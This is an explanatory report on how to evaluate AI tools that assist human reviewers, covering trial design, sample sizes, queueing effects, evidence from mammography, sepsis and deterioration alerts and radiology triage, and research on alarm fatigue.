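A randomised trial can run in live work, where reviewers see each case once. If the trial randomises by case, software randomly assigns each new case to be reviewed with or without the AI's output. Changes over time, such as in staffing or the mix of patients, then affect both groups equally.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used this design in a simulation. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an AI model. In a random selection of consultations, the doctor saw suggestions from a separate diagnostic assistant. The assistant also ran in the background of the others, so the researchers could check how often doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its advice.

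When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The symptoms that misled the assistant presumably misled doctors too, so not all of the 55.8% should be attributed to over-reliance. The trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the 17-point difference. Cusacovich and colleagues did not let either group consult other sources, so the comparison isn't with normal practice. The authors' affiliations include the assistant's maker.

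Randomising by case risks contamination between the groups. A reviewer may learn from the AI and apply the lesson to unassisted cases, which makes the AI look less useful than it is. Or the reviewer may come to rely on the AI and do worse without it, which exaggerates its benefit.

Queues create another form of contamination. If the AI moves some cases forward, the comparison cases wait longer, which makes the AI's benefit look larger than it is. It is therefore better to test triage software by switching it on and off for the whole queue, for example in randomly chosen weeks.

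Randomising by reviewer, so that each person works either with or without the AI, makes habits formed with the AI less likely to affect unaided reviews, although colleagues can still pass them between groups. A few very good or very bad reviewers in one group can obscure the AI's effect, so the trial needs many reviewers.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review that draws on the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline, says reports of such trials should explain how people interacted with the AI and how the trial handled the AI's errors. A related guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers smaller, early studies in live care. For these studies, the review recommends examining automation bias, how often clinicians override the AI, and unintended effects on their work.

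Prospective trials of AI medical devices remain rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. This method would miss unregistered studies, but probably too few to change the conclusion. Regulators don't always ask for a trial. An August 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices, as described in Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), sets out a range of acceptable evidence, from old patient records through shadow mode to a prospective or randomised study "where warranted".

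### Studying a rollout

Often an organisation has already decided to introduce the AI everywhere. It can still test the AI's effects with a stepped-wedge trial, in which all sites start without the AI and switch to it one group at a time, in random order, until every site has it. Hospital researchers have used this design to study other safety measures. For example, Griffey and colleagues cite a trial of standardised patient handovers in children's intensive care units.

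The main threat is a secular trend, a change over time unrelated to the AI. Most of the data without AI come from the early months and most with AI from the late ones. If missed events were already falling, the analysis would attribute that fall to the AI unless it adjusted for calendar time. The adjustment is possible because, in the middle months, some sites have the AI and others don't. It gets harder if the AI's effect grows as staff learn to use it, or if the supplier updates the model partway through the study. Staff who work at several sites can also carry new habits to sites that don't have the AI yet.

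A before-and-after study compares last year without AI to this year with it. The two periods don't overlap, so the AI's effect is mixed up with every other change, such as new staff, a different season or a new way of counting events.

Without monthly figures over several years and a similar site that never introduced the AI, a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about misses. Organisations tend to buy software after a bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one anyway. Chance alone also often produces differences as large as a fall from 27 missed events out of 180 flagged one year to 20 out of 180 the next, a drop of about a quarter.

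### Why a speed gain needs a limit on misses

Reviewers can get through flags fastest by agreeing with the AI every time, so a claim that AI speeds up review is worth little without evidence about misses. A finding of "no significant difference in misses" is poor evidence if the study was small.

Suppose reviewers with AI check 180 real events, reviewers without it check another 180, and each group misses 27, or 15%. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from 7.4 percentage points fewer misses with AI to 7.4 points more. The study could therefore report no difference even if the true miss rate with AI were around 22%.

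A non-inferiority margin deals with this. It is the largest increase in misses the researchers would accept in return for the time saved, and they set it before the study starts. They can claim the AI is no worse only if the upper end of the interval stays below the margin. The study above would fail this test with a margin of 3 points.

There is no formula for choosing the right margin. A margin of three percentage points would allow about five more missed events a year among the 180 flagged ones, which might be tolerable for minor medication errors but is hard to defend for credible threats of violence. A study can also pass because researchers were careless in classifying events as missed, since those errors can make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

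Speed is much easier to study because every flag provides a review time, whether or not the event is real. If reviews take ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of eight, about 250 flags per group are enough to detect a saving of two minutes. A platform with 5,170 flags a year would collect enough for both groups in five weeks, but those weeks would contain only about 17 real events. The platform would have solid evidence of a speed gain and almost none about whether reviewers missed more real events.

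### How many events does a study need?

Suppose researchers hope to show that AI assistance reduces the share of flagged events that reviewers miss from 15% to 10%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (a two-sided 5% significance level). The standard formula is:

events per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

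p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With miss rates of 0.15 and 0.10, the study needs about 680 real events per group, or 1,360 in total. At 180 flagged events a year, it would take over seven years, by which time the organisation would almost certainly have replaced the AI.

Other aims and designs give very different numbers:

| Aim | Design | Real events needed | Years at 180 a year |
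|---|---|---|---|
| Show that misses fall from 15% to 10% | Separate groups | 1,360 | 7.6 |
| Show the same | Each event judged with and without AI | 340 | 1.9 |
| Show that misses rise by less than 3 points | Separate groups | 4,450 | 25 |

The second row assumes that reviewers catch 8% of all events only with the AI and 3% only without it. Judging each event both with and without the AI requires a much smaller sample because differences in difficulty between events cancel out. It also shows the 3% that the AI causes reviewers to miss, whereas a trial with separate groups shows only the net gain of 5 percentage points.

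All of these figures treat each decision as independent, which is too optimistic. A reviewer who misses one event is more likely than average to miss another, so 68 decisions by one person carry less information than single decisions by 68 people. If each reviewer judges m events, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two decisions by the same reviewer, then:

effective sample = number of decisions / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

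If a trial randomises by reviewer and has ten reviewers per group, each judging 68 events, each group makes 680 decisions. With a correlation of only 0.05 between decisions by the same reviewer, the effective sample size is 680 divided by 4.35 (1 + 67 × 0.05), or about 156 independent decisions per group.

Giving the same ten reviewers more events won't make the trial large enough, because the effective sample can't exceed the number of reviewers divided by ρ, which is 200. To reach 680, each group needs more than 34 reviewers. Fifty reviewers with 41 events each would be enough, but that requires 2,050 real events per group. Randomising by case reduces this problem because each reviewer works both with and without AI and so provides their own comparison.

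Reusing the same cases has a similar effect. With 4,620 pairs of responses, Cırıl and colleagues calculated a statistical power above 99.9%. Their test treated the pairs as independent, although they came from 231 doctors looking at the same 20 images. Only five images showed a subtle collapsed lung, so the results for subtle cases depend heavily on which five they picked. Cusacovich and colleagues took the better approach of using a statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors and between cases.

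### Why laboratories add more events

In the original queue, 3.5% of flags are real, so reviewers would have to read about 19,500 flags to see 680 real events. If half the cases were real, they would have to read 1,360. Laboratory studies therefore use a higher share of real events, which is often the only practical way to measure misses when events are rare.

The drawback is that some results no longer apply to ordinary work. In the Turkish study, the share of responses in favour of a CT scan rose by 31.6 percentage points for X-rays with a collapsed lung and by 5.7 points for those without. Taken at face value, these figures mean that if half of patients had a collapsed lung, about 15% of the additional scans would go to patients without one. If one patient in a hundred had a collapsed lung, that share would be about 95%.

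Researchers can redo that arithmetic for any base rate, but in doing so they assume that doctors would look just as carefully, and demand just as much evidence, if 99 X-rays out of 100 were normal. It is harder to correct for how people behave when they know that they are being tested, that no patient will suffer from a mistake and that about half the cases show a real problem.

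## Does AI make review faster, and are fewer events missed?

A Swedish breast-screening trial provides the best evidence that AI can reduce reviewers' work without making them miss more events. A large randomised trial on hospital wards found fewer deaths in units with an AI early warning system, but most studies of ward alerts can't separate the AI's effect from other changes in care. Results for software that reorders radiologists' queues are mixed, partly because moving a scan forward saves little time when the queue is short.

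### Breast screening

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious findings for them.

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves an average of 1.12, so about seven in eight women had a single reader. The 44% figure doesn't measure reading time or show whether women got their results sooner.

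In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues measured missed events by counting interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that a doctor diagnoses before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

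The interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the 20% non-inferiority margin the researchers had set. This is good evidence that AI-supported screening isn't much worse than double reading. It doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the true rate could be anywhere from about a third lower than with double reading to nearly a fifth higher.

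Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. It is tempting to read the rise in sensitivity as a large fall in missed cancers, but the underlying counts tell a more complicated story:

| Approximate counts, calculated from the published rates | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
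| Total | 420 | 355 |

Radiologists in the AI group found about 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from cancers that would probably not have appeared within two years. Some of these would have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). These results are encouraging, but the paper presents the comparisons as descriptive.

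Fewer than 1% of the women in MASAI had cancer, so the trial avoids the artificial case mix of laboratory studies. But its workload result depends on the Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram, and a clinic that uses one has no second reading to cut. The trial also can't show how much the AI's marks helped on their own, because it changed both the number of readers and the information they saw. And sepsis teams can't tolerate a delay of days, as a breast-screening programme can.

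### Alerts for deteriorating patients

Hospital rapid response teams are clinicians with critical care skills who go to a ward when a patient suddenly gets worse. Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when 11 hospitals in the RWJBarnabas Health system in New Jersey began to alert these teams automatically. The alerts came from the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores patients from their electronic records.

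*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software recalculates each score every 15 minutes from 31 variables and notifies the team's mobile devices when a score exceeds 60. It sends nothing if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the flagship hospital first adjusted the system because it was too sensitive, and chose to alert the response team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor.

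The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Mortality among them fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The response team was called during 37.5% of their hospital stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Pennic writes that the study "proved" that the notifications drove the fall in deaths. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that, and several other explanations remain open:

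- **Other changes in care.** AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* reports that the health system also introduced a sepsis alert and began reviewing patient deaths. Rutgers Health says the researchers themselves credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications.
- **Different patients.** The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment and by 18% after adjustment for risk, so measured differences between patients explain part of the fall. Unmeasured differences could explain more.
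- **Different record-keeping.** If nurses start to record vital signs more often, the software may catch brief abnormal readings and put more moderately ill patients in the high-risk group. Mortality in that group would then fall even if nobody's care improved.
- **Deaths elsewhere.** A visit from the response team can lead to a conversation about end-of-life care. A patient who then goes to a hospice doesn't count as a hospital death.

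The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The adjusted fall is equivalent to about 3.3 deaths per 100 patients, while the team saw about 12 more patients per 100. If these extra visits were the only cause, they would have prevented one death for every three or four patients seen. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway could explain some of the benefit, but the other changes probably contributed too.

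Patients just below the alert threshold are a useful comparison group because they are nearly as ill as those just above it but don't trigger a notification. If mortality fell by the same amount in both groups over the same period, the notifications are unlikely to be the cause.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 patients in four general medicine units at one academic hospital, which used the same Epic index. It uses regression discontinuity, a method that looks for a sudden change in outcomes at a threshold. Scores above the threshold triggered an alert to nurses and doctors, but patients just above it should otherwise differ little from those just below. The alerts were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in a combined outcome of calls to the response team, transfers to intensive care,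 and cardiac or respiratory arrests.

This design is stronger, but its result applies mainly to patients near the cut-off, who are not the sickest. The combined outcome is also hard to interpret because it counts fewer calls to the response team as a success, whereas at RWJBarnabas more calls were a sign that the system was working. Both readings can be reasonable, since RWJBarnabas sent alerts to the response team and this hospital sent them to the staff already caring for the patient. But a nurse and doctor who respond to an alert themselves may have less need to call the team, which would improve the outcome even if no patient avoided harm.

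St. Luke's Health Network in Pennsylvania uses the same index and reports that cardiac arrests fell by 34% between 2022 and 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke's Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests*. The figures come from the network itself and have no comparison group, so they add little evidence.

The best ward evidence comes from a trial of a different system, CONCERN, which uses a machine-learning model to analyse what nurses record. NEJM Journal Watch reports that researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use CONCERN or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also had shorter stays.

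A general improvement in care can't explain the difference, since both groups of units ran at the same time. But a relative fall of about 42% is very large for a warning system, and other hospitals need to repeat the result before anyone relies on the exact figure. The trial also tested the score and the response together, so it doesn't show how many events reviewers missed or how quickly they acted on each warning.

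### Prompt responses to sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss its sepsis alerts. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and Adams and colleagues analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients*. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

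The TREWS study compared patients whose clinicians responded quickly to an alert with patients whose clinicians did not. Because every patient had an alert and the responses were not randomly assigned, the difference of 3.3 deaths per 100 septic patients does not establish that TREWS prevented those deaths.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that confirming an alert has no effect at all on survival, and that a hospital has two wards with 1,000 septic patients each. The well-staffed ward confirms most alerts promptly and also provides better care in general:

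| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed ward | 800 | 200 | 12% |
| Short-staffed ward | 200 | 800 | 18% |
| Mortality in both wards together | 13.2% | 16.8% | |

Mortality is 3.6 percentage points lower among patients with prompt confirmation, even though confirmation has no effect on it. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but a ward's workload and its staff's attentiveness are hard to adjust for.

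Bias can also hide some of the benefit of a quick response, because clinicians may respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. In other cases, a doctor may already suspect sepsis when the alert arrives, so confirming it reflects good care rather than causing it. The TREWS result is consistent with the system being useful, but it doesn't show how many patients would have died without it.

A fairer comparison group would be patients whose alerts nobody saw. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in which some units received alerts about deterioration, while the software generated alerts for other units but withheld them. The groups therefore don't depend on how quickly clinicians responded, although the researchers did not assign patients at random.

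*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand that measured how quickly sepsis patients received antibiotics. With a machine-learning alert, 68% received them within an hour of arriving in the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. The gap narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points by three hours. The alert therefore brought treatment forward for some patients, but most would have received it within the hour anyway.

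### Why faster reading need not mean faster action

Suppose one reviewer can handle 60 flags an hour, or one a minute on average. If flags arrive at random times and some take much longer to review than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review:

mean time to completion = 1 / (flags the reviewer can handle per hour − flags arriving per hour)

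With 50 flags an hour, the delay is 6 minutes, of which one is review and five are waiting. With 57 flags an hour, it is 20 minutes. This 14% increase in flags more than triples the delay because the reviewer has very little spare time to catch up after a busy spell. At 60 or more flags an hour, the queue keeps getting longer.

AI assistance that lets the reviewer handle 66 flags an hour would cut the average delay from 20 minutes to under 7. If the organisation then lowers its threshold and the system raises 10% more flags, the average goes back up to about 18 minutes. Each review is still faster, but the patient or the person under threat waits almost as long as before.

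At the other extreme, a reviewer with 10 flags an hour finishes each one in 1.2 minutes on average, so faster reading can save only seconds per flag. In either case, a confirmed flag may then join another queue, such as a doctor's list of patients to see. Time saved in review makes little difference if the doctor is the bottleneck.

Reordering works differently. Suppose the reviewer reads every case, whether or not the AI has flagged it, and always takes a flagged case next. This adds no capacity, so unflagged cases wait longer. If f is the share of the reviewer's time that goes to flagged cases, then:

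average wait for unflagged cases = average wait without reordering / (1 − f)

The wait for flagged cases is much shorter, because they queue only behind one another and whatever case the reviewer has already started. Adding the one-minute review gives these times to completion:

| Cases per hour | Share flagged | Without reordering | Flagged cases | Unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 6 min | 1.9 min | 6.5 min |
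| 57 | 10% | 20 min | 2.0 min | 22 min |
| 57 | 50% | 20 min | 2.8 min | 37 min |

In the second row, an AI with 90% sensitivity reduces the average time for a real event from 20 minutes to about 4, but the one event in ten that it fails to flag takes 22 minutes. Missed events wait longer when there are more false alarms. In the third row, where the AI flags half of all cases, flagged events are still reviewed quickly, but a missed event takes 37 minutes, nearly twice as long as without the AI.

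In *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) calculated average waiting times before and after a hospital introduces triage software, with several radiologists and different levels of priority. They varied the software's accuracy, the reading speed and the number of scans arriving. The software saved the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. The time savings a developer reports from one hospital therefore depend on that hospital's queue as well as the software.

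### AI-ordered worklists in radiology

Hospital studies fit this pattern fairly well. *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2021) describes software that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans and was introduced in three stages. It first showed radiologists a pop-up message, then marked flagged scans in their worklist, and finally moved those scans up the list. Neither the pop-up nor the mark shortened waiting times. With reordering, flagged scans waited about 12 minutes and unflagged ones about 15.

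Saving three minutes is useful in an emergency, but it is small compared with the time a patient waits for a scan or surgery. The failure of the first two stages is more instructive. Flagging a scan does not get it read sooner if the radiologist keeps reading scans in the old order.

*Radiologist Worklist Reprioritization Using Artificial Intelligence* (Batra, Xi and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger gain for clots in the lung. After the department began using AI to reorder its reading list, the average time to a finished report for scans showing a clot fell from about 60 minutes to 48. Almost all of the reduction came from a shorter wait before reading began. This was a before-and-after study, so the software may not account for all of it.

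*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) compared periods with and without AI triage at one centre, using nearly 10,000 scans. It found no such benefit in the time to a report or in the radiologists' accuracy. AI triage has little to improve where radiologists already read emergency head scans promptly and rarely miss a bleed. It could still help elsewhere, but a hospital should measure how long its scans wait to be read before assuming so.

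### Records and security alerts

Outside imaging and ward alerts, researchers have often measured how long the software takes but not how long a person takes to check its output. The incident-report studies that Ferrara and colleagues reviewed, for example, mostly examined how well software sorts reports.

*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that extracts information from the records of eye-surgery patients, including complications that lasted more than three months. For 91 patients with a total of 5,834 documents, the tool took an average of 80 seconds per patient, compared with 25.2 minutes for a clinician working by hand. The tool extracted 94% of the information correctly and the clinician extracted 83% correctly, judged against a consensus of three other reviewers.

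The accuracy is impressive, especially for a tool built on a 2024 model. But the 80 seconds covers only the software's time. Human review would take longer, because a clinician has to check each answer against the source. Accuracy across 16 kinds of information is also a poor measure of missed complications, because most of those items, such as the type of lens, are not events.

Security teams review alerts about possible cyberattacks much as nurses review sepsis alerts. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that organisations that adopted a generative AI assistant resolved security incidents about 30% faster on average. They used data from live operations, which is a strength, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences prevent a causal conclusion. They also work for Microsoft, which sells such an assistant. Faster resolution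 doesn't show whether analysts missed fewer attacks.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

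The loss was concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as reviewing flags does. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. That pattern would be consistent with people often overruling good advice and accepting bad advice.

Researchers published these experiments between 2020 and mid-2023, before current AI systems existed. If AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, the pattern suggests that more combinations of people and AI will now perform worse than the AI alone. That is an extrapolation, and newer systems may also explain their reasoning in ways that help people catch errors.

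The comparison with the better of the two also isn't always relevant. A hospital that can't legally or sensibly let software treat patients on its own needs to know whether its staff do better with AI than without, and the average result on that question was positive. MASAI showed that radiologists with AI could do about as well as two radiologists without it, or better, with far fewer readings. The trial had no group in which AI read mammograms alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

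Two later, narrower reviews found that researchers have seldom measured what happens to patients. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* examined the results of using the model as well as its accuracy. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of AI triage in real primary care up to November 2025 and found four. All four tested rule-based tools rather than machine learning, and none directly measured harm to patients.

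## What do frequent false alarms do to reviewers?

The reviewer in the worked example sees about 28 false alarms for every real event. In laboratory experiments, people who get many false alarms often take longer to act on true ones, and hospital staff leave many alarms unanswered. The usual explanation is alarm fatigue, meaning slower, rarer or less careful responses after exposure to many alarms that needed no action. But nurses may have good reasons for not answering an alarm, and the evidence that alarm fatigue harms patients is weaker than commonly assumed.

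### Four explanations for a weak response

Suppose a nurse used to answer nine alarms in ten and now answers five.

A hospital reviewer may have learned to expect false alarms. Because this expectation comes from past experience, it can be out of date. If the hospital installs a better detector, she may keep doubting its alarms until she has seen enough true ones.

A reviewer may leave alarms unanswered because she has too much to do. If she gets twelve alarms an hour and each takes six minutes to check, she would need 72 minutes to check them all, so some would go unanswered even if every one were real.

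She may have stopped noticing the sound, as people stop noticing a ticking clock. This sensory desensitisation depends on repetition, so it could have happened even if most of the alarms had been true.

Or she may notice the alarm and reasonably decide to finish what she is doing. Checking is worthwhile if

positive predictive value × benefit of catching a real event > cost of one check

At the worked example's positive predictive value of 3.5%, checking is worthwhile if catching a real event is worth more than the effort of about 29 checks. By that standard, reviewers would rarely be justified in ignoring a possible cardiac arrest, but they might be justified in dismissing a reminder about a minor drug interaction, or in waiting half a minute to see whether a brief drop in oxygen corrects itself.

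These explanations predict different things, so an experiment could in principle tell them apart:

| Explanation | What an observer would see | What should restore the response |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expectation | Responses weaken as the person experiences false alarms | A run of true alarms |
| Workload | Responses weaken in busy periods, even to a reliable alarm | More staff or fewer other tasks, with the same alarms |
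| Sensory desensitisation | The person doesn't notice the alarm, whether or not past ones were true | A new sound or display |
| Rational discount | The person notices the alarm but delays or dismisses it, especially when little is at stake | Credible news that the alarm has improved, or higher stakes |

Learned expectation and rational discount are the hardest to separate, because both change with the share of alarms that are true. The clearest test is to raise that share and tell only half the staff. If the informed half respond better at once and the others catch up slowly, the uninformed half's expectations still reflected the earlier share.

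Not everyone follows the break-even rule. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in 1995 that most participants in their experiment answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. This is a poor strategy for someone who has no other information about whether an alarm is true. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who answers every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them does so only 62.5% of the time.

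Matching would be dangerous at a low positive predictive value. In the worked example, a reviewer who opened a random 3.5% of the flags would see about 6 of the 180 real events. Real reviewers don't choose at random, since a flag usually comes with a score or a few details, but the calculation shows why an organisation shouldn't let reviewers' effort shrink in proportion to the share of flags that are real.

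### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system also provides information when it is silent. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) uses Meyer's earlier distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, is not checking or taking precautions while it is silent. A nurse complies by running to the bedside when the monitor sounds, and relies on the monitor by not looking in on a patient because it is quiet.

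In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases that are correctly left unflagged. In the worked example these values are 3.5% and 99.98%, so a reviewer has reason to doubt any single flag and little reason to worry about any single unflagged case.

Extra false alarms reduce the positive predictive value but hardly change the negative predictive value, so they should lower compliance and leave reliance unchanged. If the false alarms come from a more lenient threshold, which also catches more real events, reliance should rise.

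*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, because students had to combine two scales and check the result against a safe range that changed on every trial. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure.

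One group of students had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. In the false-alarm group, a spoken alarm announced all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, so 56% of alarms were true. In the missed-failure group, the alarm never sounded falsely but announced only 8 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

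| Average result | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm group | Missed-failure group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report a failure after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

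(The technical report's text gives the first two tracking averages the other way round, but it also says that the perfect alarm improved tracking, so the labels appear to be swapped.)

False alarms reduced compliance. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took about four times as long to confirm a true alarm as students with a perfect one, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They still confirmed 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% in the perfect-alarm group, so they missed few extra failures. Their accuracy was worse mainly because they also accepted 35% of the false alarms. This suggests that a reviewer can be slow to act on alarms and still accept too many false ones, at least when the underlying evidence is hard to read.

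The tracking results contradict the theory that false alarms lower only compliance. In the false-alarm group, the alarm never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even on trials with no alarm and no failure, they tracked significantly worse than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms therefore seem to have lowered reliance as well as compliance, whereas missed failures lowered only reliance.

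Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms, more than any other group, and the sounds may have distracted them. People may also notice false alarms more readily than misses and conclude that the whole system is bad. Or students may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. Looking in advance would make sense when an alarm sounds on nine trials out of ten, but much less sense for a nurse whose monitor is usually quiet.

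Dixon and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms do more damage than misses is a poor guide to most AI review. Students whose alarm missed some failures still caught 95% of those failures, because they could see the gauge themselves. A content reviewer who sees only flagged conversations would catch none of the events that the AI missed.

### Does the loss of reliance hold up?

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether the loss of reliance depends on false alarms being easier to notice. Sixty students in Israel searched blurred images for the digit 3, which stood for a threat, in a task loosely modelled on airport luggage screening. In the assisted blocks, a red or green signal before each image indicated "threat" or "no threat". The two messages were equally visible, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

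The researchers measured reliance as a change in the decision criterion, meaning how much more evidence students required to call something a threat after a green signal than after no signal. Students relied on green signals when 95% of red signals were correct but not when only 75% were, although 90% of green signals were correct in both groups. By contrast, students' compliance with red signals was about the same whether 75% or 95% of green signals were correct.

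Simple visibility can't explain this result. People may pay more attention to alarms than to silences even when both are on the screen, or they may fear misses so much that any doubt about the system makes them check. A later article, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), reports the same asymmetry in response times but not in the participants' own estimates. Asking staff whether they trust a silent system may therefore fail to reveal that false alarms have changed their behaviour.

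Distrust also hurt performance. With signals from the less accurate systems, students reached a d' of about 1.5 to 1.6, but they would have reached 1.93 by always following the signal. With the more accurate systems, they reached 2.1 to 2.4, compared with a possible 3.03. Judging blurred digits is an artificial task, and half of the images contained a target, so these figures don't predict how a radiologist would do. But they show that people can give a system too little weight even when they get immediate feedback on its accuracy.

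More false alarms improved performance in another experiment, Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. For twelve pilots, the alert made as many false alarms as misses. For another twelve, the alert had a lower threshold, so it made four times as many false alarms as misses.

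The pilots with the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d' of 3.38 compared with 1.89). They also tracked better (average error of 245 compared with 274). Overall response times did not differ significantly, although responses were about a second slower in the easier version of the tracking task. Here, fewer misses seem to have let the pilots ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent, as the theory predicts.

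The two alerts were more similar than the ratios suggest. In the version with a simple on-off alert, the lower threshold raised false alarms from 10 to 16 and cut missed conflicts from 10 to 4. The share of alerts that were false rose only from 22% to 28%, compared with 44% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. The two groups of pilots were in separate experiments, and Wickens and Colcombe say they cannot fully explain such a large gain in accuracy.

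Accepting a few more false alarms to avoid misses can therefore be worthwhile when most alerts are real. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending this conclusion to systems that look for rare events, where well under half of alerts may be real. In the worked example, 3.5% of alerts are real, which is far outside the range that any of these experiments tested.

### How many hospital alarms are false?

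Hospital monitors produce more alarms than any laboratory study has reproduced. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for 31 days, a total of 2,558,760 alarms from the monitors of 461 patients.

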